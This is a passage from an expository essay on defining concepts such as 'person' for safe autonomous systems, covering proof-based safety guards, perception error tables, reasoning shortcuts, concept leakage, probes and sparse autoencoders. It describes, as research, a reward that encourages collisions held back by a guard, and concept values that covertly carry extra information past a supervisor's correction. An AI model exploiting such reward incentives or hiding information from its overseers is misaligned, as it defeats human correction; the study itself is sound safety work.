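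A language model drafts each rule from safety documents and cites the exact sentences that support it, and a human expert accepts, corrects or rejects the draft. This produced 92 rules in two days. On a set of home-safety tasks, Wu and colleagues report no hazardous actions and a goal-condition rate of 77.3%, the highest of the methods they compared. This rate measures how much of each task the robot completed. Plans needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average.

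Because a human checks the rules, they are easier to trust than a language model's assessment of its own plan, but the facts about the scene get no such check. If the vision model records a metal-rimmed bowl as ceramic, the reasoner can validly derive that the bowl may go in the microwave. Asking the user helps when the vision model omits a fact, but not when it supplies a wrong one. So the finding of no hazardous actions is evidence about these tasks, and the proofs cover only the scene as described.

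### Assuming a limit on perception errors

When the important concept is a position, designers can define it physically and use the network to measure it. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) do this in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* for systems that learn from images by trial and error. They train an object detector to find only the objects that matter for safety. Before each action, a monitor derived from a machine-checked proof checks whether the action is safe given the detected positions. If it isn't, the program replaces it with a randomly chosen safe action. The learning system still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector doesn't detect.

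They compared a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with and without this guard.

| Simulated task | Unsafe actions without the guard | With it | Final reward without the guard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some symbols and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow a car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clear up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

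In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the system earns rewards for cleaning them up. The reward therefore encourages collisions, but the guard still prevents them.

Under the theorem behind these results, the *detected* positions are always safe. To extend this to the actual positions, Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector places every object within a distance ε of its true position. The designers can then add ε to the required gap, as in the distance rule for imprecise positions.

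Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The assumptions seem reasonable for their simulations, where the objects look so simple that one picture of each was enough to generate the training data. They are too strong for a warehouse, where a detector may miss a crouching worker entirely.

### Measuring how often perception fails

A less demanding approach is to assume that the network will sometimes be badly wrong and measure how often. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

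The researchers replace the camera and the network with a table of errors measured on 11,108 images. For heading, which they divide into three classes, the table is:

| Actual class | Network outputs 0 | Network outputs 1 | Network outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

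At every step, the model of the taxiing aircraft draws an estimate using these probabilities, the controller steers based on that estimate, and the aircraft moves. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever breaks one of the two limits. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the table.

The percentages are estimates. The network classified none of the 2,101 class 1 images as class 2, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate confidence intervals for the final result. They also add a run-time guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network. About 82% of the images pass. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of consecutive failures.

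The model draws the error for each image independently, so an aircraft that stays in heading class 2 has about an 11% chance of three wrong estimates in a row. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes one wrong estimate will probably cause the next one too, so the long runs of errors that take an aircraft off the tarmac may be more common than in the model. The analysis also assumes that the mix of images in operation is the same as in the test set.

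*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly that last assumption can fail. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light and 53.87% of those taken in the dark. A table that pooled equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which understates its accuracy in bright light and overstates it in the dark.

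Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition and treat a journey as a sequence of stretches. The chance of failure over two stretches is the chance of failing in the first, plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. With a 1% risk on a bright stretch and a 5% risk on a dark one, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. The full calculation also tracks where the aircraft is when the light changes, because entering the dark near the edge is more dangerous. They also derive bounds that hold for any order of conditions, so nobody has to predict when a cloud will pass. But an expert still has to list the conditions and supply images of each, and the bounds don't cover a condition missing from the list, such as fog.

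In this kind of analysis, the network estimates "distance from the centre line" but does not define it. The distance is a physical quantity, and the table records how well the network estimates it. A warehouse operator could treat "person_ahead" in the same way, with one table for people in vests and another for people in dark coats, as long as someone labels the pictures correctly.

### Specifying the whole system

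A designer who follows Seshia and colleagues in specifying only the behaviour of the whole system, such as "no collision", does not need to define a person in terms of pixels. Many perception errors then stop mattering. For example, a robot that mistakes a worker for a pillar still brakes. Counterexamples are also easier to interpret, because each describes a run in which the robot hits something, and the error cannot come from a second network. Seshia and colleagues would still give the learned component a specification for testing, but only a "likely" one, which software could infer from examples of the component's behaviour.

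"Collision" still needs a referent. In the environment model, it might mean that the distance between the robot's body and another solid body has reached zero. The model must therefore contain bodies with shapes and positions, and it must describe what the sensors report about them, because the controller acts on those reports. The specification no longer mentions perception, but the environment model now includes an assumption about it. That assumption could be a limit on the detector's error, as in the work by Hunt and colleagues, or a measured table like the one for TaxiNet. Seshia and colleagues themselves note that a minimum-distance rule determines which sensors a vehicle needs in order to check that it is obeying the rule.

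This is the best choice for the warehouse robot as long as it only has to avoid things, because an error table is easier to test than a network's concept of a person. If the robot also has to push boxes out of the aisle, a "no collision" rule forbids part of its job. The designers could limit the force of any contact instead, which requires no categories, but a gentle push can still knock someone off a ladder. If they want the robot to push boxes and stop for people, they again need a definition of "person", and the only one they have is a trained network.

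## Concepts learned from rules and labels, and the wrong meanings they acquire

A network must learn from examples how to distinguish people from boxes. Two designs are intended to teach named concepts to a network while it learns its task.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model as having two parts. An encoder predicts a value for each concept from the image, and a second part computes the answer from those values. Each training example includes an image, the right answer and human labels for the concepts. For the warehouse robot, the concepts could be "person", "box" and "wet floor", and the answer could be a top speed.

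A neuro-symbolic model also predicts concepts first, but it usually has no labels for them. Its designers write a logical rule that links the concepts to the answer. During training, the network has to find concepts that give the right answers under that rule. This is much cheaper than labeling what is in each picture, because records of what drivers or robots did often exist already.

### Learning when to stop

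Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use a self-driving car as their example. The rule, simplified to two concepts, is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data are camera images, each labeled with the correct action, "stop" or "go".

DeepProbLog, one of the systems they study, calculates the probability of an action by adding the probabilities of all combinations of concept values that lead to it. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 90% and "pedestrian" 20%. The car may go only if there is neither, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so "stop" gets 92%. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct action more probable.

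This can strengthen the wrong concept. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the untrained network happens to give "red light" 60% and "pedestrian" 30%. "Stop" then has a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. Raising "red light" by ten percentage points would increase this to 79%, while raising "pedestrian" by ten would increase it only to 76%. Training therefore favours "red light", the wrong concept, because it started with the higher probability.

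### Twenty-seven ways to be right

Marconato and colleagues call the result a reasoning shortcut. Let X be the image, G the true concept values and C the learned ones. A reasoning shortcut is a learned distribution p(C | X) that meets two conditions:

- It gives the training answers the highest likelihood that any model of its kind can achieve.
- It differs from the true distribution p*(G | X).

Training for longer can't remove a shortcut, because the model already fits the answers as well as possible.

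To count the shortcuts, they assume that each image determines the true concepts, that the true concepts determine the answer, and that the network can learn any mapping. A network that is always certain then amounts to a function α from true values to learned values. If β is the rule, the number of functions that always give the right answer is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

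where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the car, the count goes as follows:

1. There are four possible situations: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. A mapping assigns one of these four readings to each situation, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings.
2. If there is neither, the right answer is "go". Only the reading "neither" produces it, which leaves one choice.
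3. In each of the other three situations, the right answer is "stop". Three readings produce it, which leaves three choices each time.
4. The total is 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

One of the 27 groundings is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The training data in this example already contain every possible situation, so more images wouldn't rule out any of the shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) makes the same point about infinite data.

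In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of mappings by Mᴹ. For a real driving dataset with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues calculate 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ mappings for the actions "move forward" and "stop", a number with nearly 700 digits.

One of the car's shortcuts swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". Unlike Putnam's exchange of the diamond and the brick, this swap preserves only the answers to one rule, so a different rule can expose it.

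### What happens in an emergency

On ordinary trips, a car that swaps the concepts of red light and pedestrian drives exactly as well as one that has them right. But engineers could reuse its network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency and must still stop for pedestrians. During an emergency, that ambulance would run over someone who stepped into the road on a green light, because the network would report a red light and no pedestrian, and the rule would allow the ambulance to continue.

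Other mappings besides the swap are also dangerous. An ambulance hits someone whenever its network reads "pedestrian only" or "both" as "red light only", and 15 of the 27 mappings make at least one of these mistakes. Similarly, if the warehouse robot learned its concepts from the rule "stop for a person or a box" and its operators later allowed it to push boxes, it might push a worker.

The concepts can also mislead people who never change the rule. An engineer who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will get the explanation "red light". If the engineer uses the network as a specification network for "pedestrian", a proof that the car stops whenever the network detects a pedestrian may only show that it stops for red lights.

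Now suppose the developers add emergency trips to the training data, with the correct action for each. The system can identify which trips are emergencies, and the trips cover all four situations.

| True situation | Readings that fit ordinary trips | Readings that also fit emergency trips |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Red light only |
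| Pedestrian only | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Pedestrian only, both |
| Both | Red light only, pedestrian only, both | Pedestrian only, both |
| Number of mappings | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

An ambulance in an emergency should go when the light is red and there is no pedestrian, so the reading must not include a pedestrian. An ordinary car should stop in the same situation, so the reading must include a red light. The ambulance must stop when there is a pedestrian, so the reading must then include one. All four remaining mappings therefore identify pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they report a red light while a pedestrian is in the road, which affects neither rule.

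Emergency trips help because the correct action in an emergency is effectively a label for "pedestrian". Developers would end up with the same four mappings if they labelled only that concept in every ordinary image.

### Shortcuts in practice

The count shows that shortcuts exist, but training might still tend to find the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does, using DeepProbLog and two other methods: the semantic loss, which penalises a network when its concepts and answers break the rule, and logic tensor networks, which use a logic with degrees of truth.

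In one task, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The training data include all 100 pairs. Researchers trained 30 near-optimal models with each of three methods and found shortcuts in 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% of them. When they made the network process each digit separately, none of the models had a shortcut. Pairs of equal digits prevent shortcuts in this case, because a network that has to interpret both 3s in "3 + 3 = 6" in the same way can only interpret them as 3.

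Separate processing was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, in either order. A network can misread 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and still get all these sums right. The table shows F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

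| Method | Score for sums | Score for digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

The driving data are more realistic, with about 16,000 training frames from real traffic labelled for four actions and 21 concepts. One of the rules is that the road is clear if and only if there is no obstacle. The driving experiment used only DeepProbLog, which guarantees that the predicted actions obey the rules.

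| How they trained the model | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty that spreads predictions over more concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts from labels alone, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A developer who compared only the action scores would choose one of the two models trained without concept labels, which learned the worst concepts. Shortcuts don't account for all the errors, since a network trained directly on the labels reaches only 60.3. Some labels were also poor. In many images where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked the concepts that permit it as absent.

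In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a long survey published in July 2026, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues find shortcuts throughout the literature but can't say how common they are in deployed systems. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only need accurate answers to the original task. A developer who will never reuse the car's concepts or read its explanations can ignore the shortcuts.

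### Comparing the remedies

Developers can check for shortcuts before training a model. The 2024 benchmark suite includes countrss, a program that uses the rule and the available data to estimate the number of shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether the constraints allow only the intended mapping.

If shortcuts are possible, the developers can choose from several remedies. The second column below shows the counting formula applied to the car, and the measurements are for DeepProbLog.

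| Remedy | Mappings left, out of 27 | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all concepts in one, two or three of the "stop" situations | 9, 3 or 1 | Driving: concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2 | People have to label images |
| Train on a second task | 4, with emergency trips | Digits: concept score of 99.8 with sums and products, 0.0 with sums alone | Someone has to find a suitable task and collect its answers |
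| Make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts | 6 | Even and odd digits: concept score stayed at 0.1 | A second network, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
| Process each object separately | 1 | Digit sums: share of models with shortcuts fell from 96.7% to 0 | Something has to locate the objects first |
| Train an ensemble that flags doubtful concepts | 27 | Driving: calibration error fell from 0.84 to 0.58 | Several networks instead of one |

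Concept labels are the most dependable remedy, but it matters which situations the developers label. If they label only images with a pedestrian and no red light, nine mappings remain. Three of these still treat a scene with both as having only a red light, so an ambulance could hit someone crossing in front of a red light. Labeling both situations that include a pedestrian leaves three mappings, all of which detect every pedestrian. The worst remaining error is that the ambulance mistakes a red light for a pedestrian and stops.

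Labels that rule out every shortcut in theory can still fail in training, because the count of shortcuts covers only perfect solutions and training can settle on an imperfect one. In the task with even and odd digits, labels for 4 and 9 are enough in theory, since the sums then fix all the other digits. With these labels, the concept scores for the three methods were only 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. When Marconato and colleagues added the penalty that spreads predictions, the scores rose to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

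Prototypes require fewer labels. The network keeps a few labelled examples of each concept value and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) analyses how many shortcuts remain when some concepts have at least one labelled example, assuming that the concepts form separate clusters inside the network. Under that assumption, according to the 2026 survey, one example of each is as good as full labelling. But an image of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van might not fall clearly into any cluster.

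**A second task**, multiplication, worked very well in the digit experiment, where the only sums were 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A network can get all three sums right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, but it then gets the product of 0 and 2 wrong, because it calculates 1 × 1. Training on sums and products together raised the concept scores of all three methods to at least 98.3. The tasks have to be chosen with care, however. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a shortcut remains even though the network learns both the sum of two digits and which one is larger.

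**Reconstruction** prevents the network from giving two different situations the same reading, because a second network couldn't recreate both images from it. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 mappings for the three "stop" situations. One of them swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", which reconstruction allows because the second network can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the first outputs "red light". *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already warned that reconstruction may not rule out every shortcut.

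**Separate processing** would completely solve the car's problem if "red light" could depend only on the part of the image with the traffic light, and "pedestrian" only on the part with the road. But another program would have to find those parts, and if it can already recognise traffic lights and pedestrians, most of the recognition problem is already solved.

Four of the remedies the survey compares, including concept labels and prototypes, have been tried on the driving data from real traffic, and none prevented all shortcuts.

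### Flagging doubtful concepts

An ensemble is meant to reveal which concepts the shortcuts affect, without removing the shortcuts. For an image with a pedestrian and no red light, the training data doesn't determine whether the right reading is "red light only" or "pedestrian only". A network could represent this uncertainty by giving each reading 50%, and the car would still always stop.

Most neuro-symbolic models can't do this, because they predict each concept independently. If "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of 50%, the chance of neither is 25%, and the model gives "go" that probability. Training penalises this, so the network becomes confident in one of the readings.

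*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks and rewards them for learning different concepts. One network may classify a pedestrian as a red light while another classifies the same image correctly. Both predictions stop the car, and averaging them gives each concept a probability of 50%. When the rule determines a concept, the networks agree and the average stays confident. Five to ten networks are enough, according to the 2026 survey.

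On the driving data, this reduced the calibration error for concepts, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 0.84 to 0.58. The concept score rose from 34 to 42, and the action score fell from 72 to 70. An error of 0.58 is still far too large for anyone to rely on the stated confidence. The confidence is more useful for deciding what to label next, and Marconato and colleagues report that asking people about the most uncertain concepts fixes shortcuts with fewer labels. They also describe a 2026 alternative, NeSyDM, which uses a single diffusion model and matches or improves on the ensemble's calibration.

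### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models are trained with labels for their concepts, so simply swapping two concepts would show up as a training error. Their characteristic fault is leakage, in which the value of a concept carries extra information about the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male or female and encoded the name of a basketball team in the value of the concept "young", because the team helped to predict the answer.

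Leakage is possible because the encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose between the left and right aisle, each is correct half the time, and the choice has nothing to do with whether there is a box in view. The encoder could produce these values for "box":

| | Correct aisle is left | Correct aisle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Box in view | 0.9 | 0.8 |
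| No box in view | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rounded value for "box" is always correct, but the unrounded value also determines the aisle. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Here Ĉ carries one bit of information about Y, while C carries none.

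This makes the model harder to correct. If a supervisor sees that the supposed box is only a shadow and changes 0.9 to 0, this also erases the information about the aisle hidden in that number. The robot may then choose the wrong aisle even though the correction was right.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer would remove the message in this example, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form of leakage remains even with yes-or-no concepts. Rounding can also make the answers less accurate. If the designers forgot a concept that matters, such as the state of the floor, leakage may be the only way for the model to use it. Some designs therefore give the second part of the model a direct route to the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts such routes as leakage and reports that removing them can make the answers much worse.

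Another design represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for hidden information, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. Consistent with this, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 in an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 in the design with lists, where 0 means none. These figures come from a single training run of each model. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts as intended.

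A bottleneck trained without concept labels has to learn both its concepts and the rule that combines them, so it can get both wrong. The 2026 survey describes a model trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model learns to read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and then subtracts the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training data, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing combination. Concept labels help less when the rule is learned than when it is fixed, since a model can learn accurate concepts and still combine them wrongly.

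### Labels from vision-language and language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP could make concept labels much cheaper, because developers can query such a model about whether an image contains a pedestrian and use its output as the label. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that these models have learned many concepts well, because matching a vast number of images with their captions requires separating colours and shapes. The captions in effect provide both concept labels and many tasks.

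But the survey also cites studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. A network trained on their labels would copy those mistakes. If the labelling model made a mistake consistently, such as missing crouching people, it would not look like noise. The developers would still need some human labels to find such a mistake, though far fewer than to train the network from scratch.

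Language models can also invent their own concepts. In work discussed in the survey, Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted models to solve tasks by producing concepts and a program that uses them. The programs reached high accuracy even though some of the concepts were poorly grounded. Stein and colleagues call these poorly grounded concepts "symbol hallucinations". They resemble reasoning shortcuts, but no fixed rule causes them, so the counting formula doesn't apply. It is still an open question whether vision-language and language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

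## Finding concepts inside trained networks

A network trained to predict warehouse video may already represent people, because it is hard to predict where a moving shape will go next without doing so. Engineers might therefore not have to teach it the concept "person". If they could locate that concept in the network, they could read its value while the robot drives, or use it as the definition of "person" in a specification. This works only if training on prediction produces such concepts, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

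### Can prediction alone produce grounded concepts?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on form, the marks on the page, can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. After listening long enough, the octopus can imitate one of them convincingly. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it can't give useful advice.

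Harnad still holds a similar view. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a 2025 exchange with a chatbot, he calls language models ungrounded tools, like dictionaries, for users who are grounded themselves. He thinks understanding requires a robot that can match a person, in an open-ended test, at dealing with the things its words refer to. He is unimpressed by the idea of attaching a language model to a robot with a little sensory experience, and compares the result to a toddler with a dictionary.

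In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a network's internal states can refer to things in the world if the states carry information about those things and some process selected them for doing so. Training on human feedback could be such a process when it rewards true answers. On this view, a network doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to things, and having one wouldn't be enough by itself.

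Quigley and Maynard take an intermediate position. In their audit, they find that language models have interpretations that fit the intended ones and withstand small disturbances in linguistic tasks. But because the models don't interact with the world, their internal states have not been selected for success at tasks in the world.

The robot's engineers need to know whether some quantity inside the network varies with the presence of a person, and whether the network uses that quantity. Researchers can test both without settling what counts as "meaning", which is part of this dispute. They have done so most thoroughly in small artificial worlds whose true state they know exactly.

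### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board and flipping each other's tiles. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, each given only as the name of a square. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, which successfully identified what was on each square from the first network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different board, the first network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. So a network trained only on symbols had acquired something that tracked the state of the board and affected its predictions.

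Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that such a network has learned the board in the sense that matters. They train a network on Othello games and then retrain it briefly on a small, invented task. Each possible board gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the network has to predict the label from the list of moves. If it thinks in terms of boards, two games that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Averaged over many such tasks, this gives two measures:

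respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A network that always outputs 0 would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The table shows the reported scores for two network designs (1 is perfect). The "untrained" networks learned only the invented tasks and had no training on games.

| Network | Respects the board | Distinguishes boards |
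|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained on games | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Training on 20 million games made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at distinguishing different ones. Mamba improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. Yet every network in the study produced a legal move about 90% of the time.

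Vafa and colleagues also found a likely reason. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as the same. When they retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A network's activations can contain information about the board, and that information can influence the next move, even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new. The analogous worry for the robot is that its network might represent people only as far as it needs to predict video. It might not distinguish a standing worker from a shop-window dummy, because both mostly stay where they are.

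### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the physical concept of force that Newton used to explain them. In the seventeenth century, Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton later explained those paths by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same law applies to problems beyond planetary motion.

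1. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was above 0.9999.
3. They retrained it briefly to output the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
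4. They retrained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and then had a program search for the formula that best described its answers.

The search program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the search program didn't cause the wrong formulas.

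This shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the concept a physicist would want. A different model might still learn that concept through prediction. This transformer was tiny compared with current language models, and some of its designers' choices may have held it back.

### Linear probes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated those choices with linear probes, the simplest tool for locating a concept. Let hᵢ be the network's activations for example i, written as a list of numbers, and let cᵢ be the true value of the concept. A linear probe is a set of weights w and a constant b that minimise

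Σᵢ (w · hᵢ + b − cᵢ)²

If a linear function of a network's activations predicts a concept well on new examples, the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and anyone can read its value by computing one weighted sum.

Liu and colleagues first probed for position. Vafa and colleagues' transformer turned each of the 7,000 coordinate values into a separate list of numbers. These lists were initially random, so the transformer had to learn that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the lists with an R² of only about 0.86. The values cover 100 astronomical units (1 unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). If all values count equally, an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A network that doesn't represent distances accurately will have trouble representing a force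 that depends on distance. But the predicted orbits were so accurate that the later layers must recover positions in some more complicated way.

Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
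|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network with a long memory came to resemble Kepler's account of orbits, while one with a short memory came to resemble Newton's. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it would favour the Keplerian network, which does not represent the force.

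The result is less impressive than 0.999 suggests. By simple mechanics, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A probe that can recover these three positions can therefore also recover the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, even if the network never uses them as separate quantities. This doesn't explain why probes fit the total size of the force equally well, since it isn't a weighted sum of positions. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extrapolates. The probes alone don't show that the short-memory network would pass the earlier test.

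Probes can also miss a concept because the researcher described it in the wrong terms. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to read the colours of the Othello tiles. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to classify tiles by whether they belonged to the current player, rather than by whether they were black or white. If +1 stands for the current player's tile and −1 for an opponent's, and +1 stands for black's turn and −1 for white's, then a tile's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can't compute that product from them because it can only take weighted sums.

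Several findings would refute the claim that a probe has located "person" in the robot's network. A probe trained on an untrained network might do equally well, which would mean that the probe, not the network, had learned the concept. The original probe might fail on recordings from another warehouse. Or the engineers might erase the direction the probe found from the activations and see that the robot still stops for people. Only the last test concerns what the network uses. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can't show which description of the world a network uses when several are readable from its activations. In the robot's case, "person" and "high-visibility vest" may both be readable.

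### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of candidate concepts without labels. They rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in f are the features, and the columns of W₂ are their directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ, so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activation while keeping the total strength of the features low. People then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

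The second term is meant to make each feature represent one thing, but it can also merge two things into one feature. Suppose the robot's network represents "person" as the direction (1, 0) and "vest" as (0, 1), and a person in a vest produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). Two separate features would need strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, which total 1.4, while a single "person in a vest" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) would need a strength of only 1. If everyone in the recordings wore a vest, training would tend to produce the merged feature. If that feature measures how far an activation points in its direction, a worker in a dark coat, with the activation (0.6, 0), would then activate it at only 0.36. An engineer who looked at the top examples would see only people and name the feature "person", which is the mistake McDermott warned about.

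Two results from 2025 count against using these features as definitions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary classifiers built on the raw activations, across more than a hundred datasets. The tests included difficult conditions where a list of concepts should help most, such as few training examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The feature-based classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

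An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about twenty features fit it and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result.

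The dictionary also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and the autoencoders learned substantially different sets of features. An engineer who defined "person" as feature 4,812 would have to explain why a second run of the same procedure didn't produce that feature. Autoencoders can still suggest concepts that nobody thought of probing for, but those concepts need the same tests as any other candidate.

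### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction tests what a network uses, by intervening on it. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm A that might explain the network N, and claims that a certain part of the network's activations holds the algorithm's variable v. To check the claim, the researcher runs both on a base input x, but replaces the value of v with the one it has for a second input, x′:

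algorithm: A(x, with v set to its value for x′)

network: N(x, with the activations for v set to their values for x′)

The share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is low, the claim is wrong.

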